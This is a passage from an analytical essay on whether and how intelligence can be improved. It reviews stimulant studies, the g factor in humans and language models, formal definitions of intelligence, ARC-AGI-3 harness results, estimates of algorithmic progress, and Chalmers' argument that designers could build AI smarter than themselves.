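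On average, quality fell by as much as it would have if the problems had been 1.5 points harder. Despite the extra work, participants found the best answer about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and the average value of their bags fell very slightly. Their first full bag also had fewer items in common with the best answer, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically from the start. The drugs made people more persistent but not clearly faster, since the time they took per move didn't change reliably.

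People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on each drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs disrupted the good performers' methods, while poor performers gained from trying harder.

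The reversal was small for methylphenidate. The fitted slope was −0.13, so someone well above average on the placebo would typically be only a little below average on the drug. Oddly, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. With 40 participants, the general drop in quality seems much more reliable than the pattern of who gained and who lost.

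### What speed might do for intelligence

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed two ways speed could help, both of which Mashburn and colleagues discuss. A faster person may get more done before time runs out, which would matter only on a timed test. Many kinds of thinking also combine the results of earlier steps, and a faster person can reach the later steps before forgetting those results. For example, someone multiplying large numbers in their head may fail because they forget the first partial answer before they have worked out the last one.

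In the second case, faster thinking would also be better thinking, since extra time would not help the slow thinker. But this is true only if thinking speeds up more than forgetting does. If Vinge's dog had its whole mind sped up, it would forget faster too and think no better. A designer could get the same benefit by giving the slow thinker a better memory or a way to write things down.

Mashburn and colleagues instead argue that control of attention matters more than speed, partly because a person's slowest reactions predict intelligence better than their fastest ones do. This pattern is surprising if intelligence depends on top speed, but not if less able people lose focus more often. In one study, the pattern disappeared once researchers accounted for several measures of wandering attention. However, simulations have shown that slow build-up of evidence can produce the same pattern without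 any lapses in attention, so the pattern doesn't settle which account is right.

A better test is to change one thing and measure the other. When researchers gave people more to hold in working memory, they accumulated evidence more slowly, but slowing that accumulation had no substantial effect on working memory. In another experiment, people repeated speech from headphones while judging which of two lines was longer. Higher scorers usually judge the lines better, but here they did worse, presumably because they followed the instruction to put the speech first. That experiment and a similar one each had fewer than 40 participants, so both need repeating.

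Some evidence also counts against the attention account. Frischkorn and colleagues (2019) found that speed correlated with working memory and intelligence at about 0.5, while their measures of mental control had little relation to intelligence or even to one another. Mashburn and colleagues reply that such measures are often unreliable because they depend on small differences between two reaction times. That objection is reasonable, but it also means that nobody has a very good measure of the mental control that is supposed to explain intelligence. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since some of the advantage of people with better working memory seems to be in how quickly they can focus. In a task with distracting letters, they reached their best accuracy sooner than others, but only when the distractors conflicted with the target.

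The evidence favours treating speed and quality as separate targets when trying to improve a mind. The drug experiment supports this most strongly, because the same people did more work but made worse moves. The nicotine experiment is weaker evidence, because it may have been too small to detect a contribution of speed to ability. Researchers testing an intervention should therefore record the quality of each attempt as well as the time it takes. None of these interventions clearly made anyone a better thinker, so the experiments are much more useful for learning how to measure quality than how to raise it.

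## Whether there is one general ability to improve

A programme to raise general intelligence can work only if a general ability exists, and engineers need a way to measure whether it has improved. If skills in mathematics, languages and planning all depend on one underlying ability, engineers can work on that ability and expect gains in all three. Otherwise they have to improve each skill separately, and an average score could rise while one of the three got worse.

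### What g is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The correlations below are invented but are about the size psychologists find.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Memory for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
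| Pattern puzzles | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Memory for digits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The correlations between different tests are all positive and average 0.3. A statistician can then find the weighted total of the four scores that captures the most variation between people. Here that total gives arithmetic the most weight and memory the least, and it captures about 48 per cent of the variation. If the four tests were unrelated, no weighted total could capture more than 25 per cent. A person's weighted total is an estimate of their g.

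*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on real sets of tests. It also reviews the evidence that g is more than a quirk of particular tests. Versions of g from sets of tests that psychologists put together independently correlate at above 0.95, and g predicts education, job performance and health. But g leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

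### A cause or a summary

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists identified it with fast or efficient neurons, or with a particular network in the brain. If any of them is right, g is a real thing in the head, and a programme could try to increase it.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unconnected abilities, and each test draws on 30 of them at random. Any two tests will share about nine. If all the abilities matter equally, the correlation between two tests is 9/30, or 0.3, which is the average in the table. Analyzing four such tests would give a g of the usual size, even though the mind has no general ability.

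A third account, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary follows arithmetic lessons more easily, so the two skills become correlated even if they were separate at first. On this account and Thomson's, g is an index that summarises abilities without causing them, as a stock market average does with share prices.

If g is a cause, a programme to improve intelligence should look for it. In Thomson's picture, improving one small ability would help only slightly, and on only about three tests in ten, so the programme would have to improve a great many abilities. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability could spread to others, though perhaps slowly. All three accounts can produce the same table of correlations, so collecting more of this kind is unlikely to show which is right. An experimenter has to raise one ability and see whether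 the others rise too, as studies of schooling and mental practice try to do.

### Whether machines have a g

Even if human brains contain a general ability, machines might not. Chalmers raises the possibility that abilities correlated in people are not correlated in artificial systems. For example, faultless long division is evidence of a good vocabulary in a person, but not in a pocket calculator.

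Language models resemble one another much more than they resemble calculators, and researchers have looked for a g among them by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, in a sample that Krakauer puts at 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the benchmarks covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test, which could have made the factor look stronger than it is.

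Krakauer's own figure is higher still, with one factor accounting for 90 per cent of the variation. It comes from complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. However, the models came out over more than two years, during which developers improved nearly everything at once. Psychologists would get a similarly high g if they tested toddlers and adults together. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

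Language models do seem to have a general factor, but it could arise simply because they train on overlapping text from the internet and some developers use more text and compute than others. If that explains most of the factor, a high score mainly reflects how much a developer spent. A designer would learn that spending more improves many abilities together, which is useful, but would learn nothing about how to design a better model.

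Krakauer believes the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He suggests that AI is developing different kinds of ability instead of converging on one. The last figure rests on only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically produce a first factor that accounts for around 60 per cent of the variation, so the fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence of a decline.

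He also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he interprets as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. This is partly arithmetic, because once the general factor is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may well be at least two groups of abilities under the general factor.

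### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument between two AI researchers in December 2025 about whether even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the phrase is just a name for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised, and that people feel general because they can't see what they are missing. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they explore possible moves slowly and can't hold enough of them in memory.

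Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, because its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

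This partly repeats the universality objection and has the same weakness, because it depends on unlimited time. LeCun's argument is stronger once time and memory are fixed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

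That is true, but most of those problems are of no interest to anyone. A rule that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts in no pattern has about a billion separate cases, so no person could learn it, though a cheap memory card could store it. The card's advantage in storage is little evidence about whether people are general over problems that have some structure to discover.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, across all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, any rule for predicting the last toss from the first nine will be right for exactly half. But the sequences people need to predict, such as the seasons or the words in a sentence, have patterns, and a rule that detects patterns will predict them better than one that doesn't. The theorem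 therefore doesn't rule out a method that is better across all the problems people are likely to face, which is all that a programme to improve general intelligence would need.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis addressed whether an improvement at one kind of problem carries over to the rest, which is the most important question for such a programme. People could be specialised, as LeCun says, and still have a common ability behind everything they specialise in.

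### Aiming at adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI researchers give up on generality and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. For example, they doubt that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would be as good if it also had to fold laundry.

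They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is a sensible target, but an ability to learn any useful task sounds a lot like a general ability. They object to the word "general" because the range of tasks is still limited. For a programme, though, their proposal mostly moves the generality from what a system can do to how it learns. They also don't say what makes a task useful.

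Hardware speed can also distort the measure. If a tester counts hours, a system on faster hardware will adapt sooner without learning any better. Counting examples or practice attempts instead removes this advantage.

Comparing intelligence might not require a single scale. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on superintelligence, accepts that intelligence is not one quantity and points out that people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. A machine could likewise beat people on every test in a long list, and nobody would need to combine the scores to see that it was ahead. A single number is needed only when a system gains on some tests and loses on others.

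### Two formal definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they meant every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game. The agent's score is

sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

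Suppose there were only three environments:

| Description length | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25 and agent B scores about 0.16, even though B has mastered both of the more complicated environments and A can't do either. A game whose rules took 1,000 bits to describe would have a weight of about 10^−301, so mastering that one game would add practically nothing to an agent's score. But the definition does reward generality in one respect, because there are a huge number of environments of that length, and an ability that helped in a large share of them could raise the score noticeably.

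Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. I don't think this is a serious fault in a measure, since a scale can rank systems that are all far from the top. A much bigger problem is that nobody can calculate the score. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, and the length of that description also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which chess took one bit to describe, and chess would then count for half of the maximum score.

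The definition doesn't account for speed. The agent can take any amount of time over each action, so on the assignment problem, trying every matching would score the same as using the Hungarian method. To measure quality, a tester would have to limit the time for each action.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A chess program that has grandmaster skill but can't learn anything else doesn't count as intelligent, because a developer can produce skill in any one task by supplying enough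 training.

The definition is closer to what people usually mean by a quick learner, and applying it doesn't require an impossible calculation. But it is hard to decide what the learner already knew. A language model may need only three examples of a new puzzle, but it has read a large part of the internet. A person has had years of childhood and has a brain that evolved over millions of years. Either can come out as more efficient, depending on how a tester counts these.

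Chollet's definition also ignores speed, because it counts experience but not thinking time. Someone who plays ten games and then thinks for a week would score the same as someone who plays ten games and thinks for a minute. If both also had the same thinking time, the comparison would be very close to a test of quality at learning.

### A single index and a set of games

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model has taken every benchmark, so Epoch uses a statistical method to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, much as a chess rating depends on the strength of a player's opponents. Like g, the index is a summary that works well only if abilities rise and fall together. It can't show whether a developer improved one underlying ability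 or many separate ones, and a model that got better at programming and worse at science might keep the same score.

ARC-AGI-3 takes the opposite approach and uses only one kind of task, a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments that are in effect small puzzle games (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). The games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The scoring partly follows the definition of Chollet, one of the designers, because it compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. It doesn't count thinking time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says people can solve all of the games, but a typical person doesn't necessarily score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48 per cent on the public games.

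In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can continue using earlier work. Both runs used games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site.

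TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the software. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort on the standard harness. This is strange, because with reasoning turned off there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep. Something else about the way it handles long conversations may be helping, but ARC Prize doesn't explain what.

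A harness can't play the games by itself, however. OpenAI had already tried keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This gives a rough way to vary the model and the memory separately:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and conversation compressed |
|---|---|---|
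| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, non-public games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Better memory helped both models a lot. But Astra with the standard harness still did much better than Sol with the improved one, so the model matters too. The comparison isn't exact, because the games were different and OpenAI built its own version of the harness for Sol. Sol's main reported score with the standard harness was only 7.8 per cent, so it seems unlikely that Astra had the easier games.

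The 99.9 per cent therefore measures the model together with a memory system that its developer designed for it. I think that score is fairer to compare with a human one, because human players can also remember their reasoning between moves. The 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models from different developers, because they all use the same software. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

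The difference between the harnesses is also an example of a gain in quality. On the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The same model did better with fewer resources because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

Neither score establishes a general ability. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence was created. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but makes no such claim, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A system could excel at discovering the rules of small games and still be poor at research that takes months.

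### Doing without general intelligence

Chalmers has a way of avoiding most of this dispute. He shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion can replace intelligence with two more specific capacities, G and H. (His G is unrelated to the g of the psychologists.)

G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. Suppose people have a programming ability of 1 and can write a program with an ability of 1.1. If design ability keeps pace, that program can write one with an ability of 1.21, and after 49 generations programming ability will have risen more than a hundredfold. The proportionality thesis is the claim that design ability would keep pace, and it is just as uncertain for programming as for intelligence.

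H is whatever people care about, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H, however small. This weak condition allows for very slow progress. If every extra point of H took ten times as much G, each point would need about 24 generations of programs, each 10 per cent better than the last. If H levelled off at some point, the condition would fail, and programming ability could keep rising without further benefit to science.

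He loosens the argument's requirements in two ways. First, the link between G and H has to hold for only one type of system that people can build, so it doesn't matter that it fails for calculators. Second, G may raise H indirectly. For example, a brilliant programmer with no talent for chemistry might still write a program that is good at chemistry.

Programming ability is far easier to test than general intelligence, provided that the tester fixes the time allowed. But we still need experiments to find out whether it brings other abilities with it. In Krakauer's data, programming scores had a correlation of 0.90 with school arithmetic scores after he adjusted for the models' release dates, but only 0.04 with scores on a hard test of general knowledge, without that adjustment. Both figures come from small samples of models that developers had improved in many ways at once, so they can't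 isolate the effect of better programming. A more direct test would be to train a model further on programming alone and then give it reasoning problems that involve no code.

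## What counts as designing an intelligence

GPT-6 Astra learned how to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game through training, without anyone at OpenAI writing instructions for it. Whether its developers designed a better thinker therefore depends on how much of the thinking a designer has to specify.

### Three grades of design

The most demanding kind of design is to write the thinking procedure itself, from an understanding of how it works. Programmers did this with expert systems. They interviewed specialists, such as doctors who treat infections, and turned their answers into rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and this test result, suspect this bacterium". Such a program can be faster and more consistent than the doctors, and it can combine what several of them know. But somebody has to state every rule, and experts often can't explain how they reach their best judgements.

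Designers can write a system's procedure themselves, or they can specify a learning process that produces it. AlphaZero's developers gave it no advice about good chess moves, and none of them needed to know the bishop manoeuvre that a grandmaster later missed. But they wrote its search procedure themselves, so a single system can contain both kinds of design.

The Transformer, published by researchers at Google in 2017, is the type of network behind most current language models. It is also a design for learning. An earlier type of network, the LSTM (for "long short-term memory"), processes text one word at a time and must keep everything useful in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can access earlier words directly. Its designers chose how information moves through the network, but training determines what the network does with that information. The same design can learn French or computer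 code.

The least detailed kind of design is a search for better ways of learning. A program might generate 1,000 variations on a training method, train a small model with each, and keep the variations whose models score best. Selective breeding works similarly. A breeder who wants better sheepdogs mates the dogs that herd best, then mates the best herders among their puppies. Each puppy still has to learn to herd, but after many generations the puppies may learn much better, even though the breeder doesn't know what changed in their brains.

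The breeder controls only the test and the choice of parents. If the test rewards the dog that brings in the flock soonest, the breeder may just get dogs with longer legs. A search among AI training methods could likewise favour speed over quality unless every method gets the same time and compute. The search is also slow, because the only way to judge a training method is to train a model with it. If each of the 1,000 models takes a week to train, one machine needs 19 years to finish the first round.

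All of these are deliberate, because someone sets out to produce a better thinker and chooses a method likely to work. They differ in how much the designer understands about the result.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that somebody would have to build smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

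AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible ways to produce the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to produce human-level AI by 2045. Their complexity brake applies most directly to the first, so they also need a good case against the other two.

The date came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* they were answering. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. His main reply was that the brain can't contain more design information than the genome that specifies it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, which comes to about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections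 individually, so he concluded that the brain must be built largely from repeated patterns, and that scientists need to understand only those patterns.

This shows that the recipe is short, but a short recipe can still be very hard to understand. A program of a few lines can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running it. The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns. Kurzweil allowed for this by pointing out that AI systems can learn too, which turned out to be the more useful half of his reply. Another critic, Cannon (2011), argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that understanding isn't necessary, since people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand.

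Large trained models are strong evidence against the complexity brake as a limit on smarter software. Their developers had no scientific theory of cognition, yet they built systems that can work out the rules of new games. Allen and Greaves could answer that human-level AI has not clearly arrived, but that is a separate question. The models also only partly support Kurzweil's view. He expected much of the method to come from studying the brain, but the Transformer owes little to brain research.

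Chalmers had written a year earlier that the main bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The Transformer suggests he was half right. Finding the algorithm mattered a great deal, but its full advantage appeared only when it was run on a lot of hardware. Something like the complexity brake may still apply to the trained models. Researchers find it hard to explain how a large network reaches its answers, so they can't easily improve its thinking by rewriting it.

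### The bitter lesson and grown minds

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps at first. Then computers get cheaper, and methods that rely on search or learning overtake those built on human knowledge.

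Sutton thinks designers have work to do besides adding computing power. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that designers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He therefore rejects written procedures and recommends designed learning and search.

Sutton's lesson also depends on compute becoming cheaper. He says that if the available computation stayed constant, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. The definition of quality holds resources fixed, so with little compute a hand-written program may well be more intelligent. With a lot of compute, how much a method gains from more of it matters most, and people can try to design methods that gain more.

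In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training process and can read every number it sets, but they can't say how the numbers produce a particular answer. This means only that people don't write the AI's thinking themselves. A tomato grower doesn't design a tomato cell by cell either, but can choose the seed and soil to get bigger tomatoes.

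Their description does identify a real loss of control. A programmer who writes a rule knows what it is for, while someone who designs the training knows mainly what the training rewards. Developers can often predict that a bigger training run will raise a model's average score, but they have much more trouble predicting which new problems the model will solve. So people can deliberately make a system smarter without being able to choose in what ways.

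### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers argues that people could produce human-level intelligence even if nobody understands intelligence. Evolution produced it without any foresight. Since people have foresight, they should be able to do the same, and much sooner.

Evolution resembles selective breeding without a breeder, so the argument from evolution mainly supports designed search. It doesn't show that anyone could write the procedure by hand. It also supports intelligence only up to the human level, because we know of nothing smarter that evolution has produced. Chalmers relies on extendible methods to argue for intelligence beyond that level.

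Luck is a serious problem for the argument. Suppose that life arose on a trillion planets and intelligence evolved on just one. Anyone who asked how likely this was would live on that planet, and evolution would look to them like a reliable way to produce intelligence. Its success here is therefore very little evidence about the odds. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because both evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from apes, and people could have existed without them. They suggest that clever animals can evolve without extraordinary luck, though the last step to human intelligence may have required it.

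The other difficulty is the scale of the search. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and designers have neither. Whether foresight can make up for that depends on whether designers can recognise partial progress. For example, a lock with 100 on-off switches has about 10^30 combinations, and only one opens it. Someone who gets no feedback has to search through them blindly, but if a display shows how many switches are in the right position, testing each switch once is enough to open the lock.

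Evolution gets feedback too, since a slightly better brain may help an animal survive. But natural selection favors reproduction, and much of evolution's search went into traits such as digestion and resistance to disease. People can aim at intelligence directly and copy a good idea from one design into another. These are large advantages, but they help only if designers have a good test of intelligence and decent guesses about what to try.

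Language models are some evidence that Chalmers was right about foresight, because researchers got from the first computers to today's models in less than a century. But they trained the models on text written by people, which contains many results of human thinking, so they did not repeat evolution's work from scratch. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but chess was a much easier case because it has exact rules and a clear winner.

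### How much better methods have contributed

Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as from more compute, and researchers have tried to measure the two separately. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

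where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and data together. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

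The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The central estimate is 4 using one family of Meta's models and 20 using another, because the families gained different amounts from extra compute.

Other estimates don't narrow it down much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The same person wrote it and led the Rosetta Stone paper, so it isn't an independent check. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 times by looking at the models that used the least training compute to match a capability that other models had already reached. Catching up can be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one early case that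 Epoch AI describes, this preserved 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements to find out which inventions supplied the gains. Most changes made little difference, and many saved less than half the compute. The exception was the Transformer, which reached an easy target for predicting text with 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM and a harder target with 29 times less, so its advantage grew with scale.

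They then extended these trends to the amount of compute that developers were using in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The savings multiply to roughly 3,400, and the shares use logarithms so that they add up. The second row refers to the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. With 100 times more compute, for example, they should make the model about ten times larger and use about ten times more data.

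These figures are much less certain than the experiments behind them. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the trend could change the result a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which spend more time working through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks.

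Better data may have mattered more than better networks after the Transformer arrived. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This doesn't contradict the table, because their 2019 model was already a Transformer. Choosing better examples is also part of designing the learning process. Patel and Han warn, though, that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen data, and that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

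It is hard to divide the credit between compute and better recipes because the value of a recipe depends on scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, better recipes supplied slightly more than half of the yearly gain. The studies used different benchmarks and models, but the shares would be uncertain even if they had used the same ones. If an invention is worth 8 times the compute in a small model and 350 times in a large one, much of its value comes from combining it with more compute.

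It also means that a search that uses little compute could miss the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, so a designer who tested only small models would discard them. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If compute stopped growing, they might find more methods that work well with less compute.

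### Why "equivalent compute" sounds like speed

Researchers usually describe a better method by how much more compute the old method would need to match it. If a new training recipe does as well as the old one would with ten times the compute, they say it multiplies "effective compute" by ten, which makes the invention sound like a faster computer.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounds the result down. This total may be useful for forecasting, but it doesn't distinguish a company that triples its spending from one that finds a better way to learn.

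The assignment problem shows what gets lost. Counting each check of a matching as one step, the better method is worth the following increases in speed:

| Workers | Steps when trying every matching | Steps with the better method | Equivalent increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 125 | none |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 8,000 | 3 × 10^14 times |
| 100 | 10^158 | 1,000,000 | 10^152 times |

The method is the same in every row but the equivalent speedup varies, so no single multiple describes it. In the last row, matching the gain in quality through speed alone would take more speed than any computer could ever have.

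Estimates for language models have a similar weakness. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, if compute grew at its historical rate, one series of improved Transformers would show efficiency gains of 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but no growth relative to ordinary Transformers, because they would always be twice as efficient as those. And if an old method's performance levels off below the new one's, no amount of extra compute can make them equal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for such cases, noting that better algorithms can enable "qualitatively new capabilities" as well as save compute.

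Tadepalli (2026) makes the same objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to economic models that measure research on a single scale. If these models were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, the amount of work a system does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of tasks it can perform at all.

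A developer can use a better recipe to train an equally good model for less money or a better model for the same money, but only the second use makes a smarter system. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute fixed, better recipes would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5. This estimate is closer to a measure of quality than the sixfold saving is, but it holds only training compute fixed. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so part of the 0.3 may come from longer thinking.

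## The argument that designers can exceed their own intelligence

Chalmers argues that AI models can become more intelligent than the people who improve them. His argument covers the step from AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Better training recipes have made models more capable year after year, but that record doesn't show that models can exceed their designers' intelligence.

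### The extension argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to try. A worldwide ban on AI+ would not refute the argument, which concerns only what designers are able to do.

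An extendible method is by definition one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, so premises 2 and 3 are true almost automatically, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. But to make premise 3 true, the definition has to require that the method can be improved across the whole upper half of the human range. Otherwise, designers might build a machine as intelligent as an average person, then improve their method enough to match a good university student but no further. Their method would be extendible in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't yield AI+. The stronger definition makes premise 1 harder to establish.

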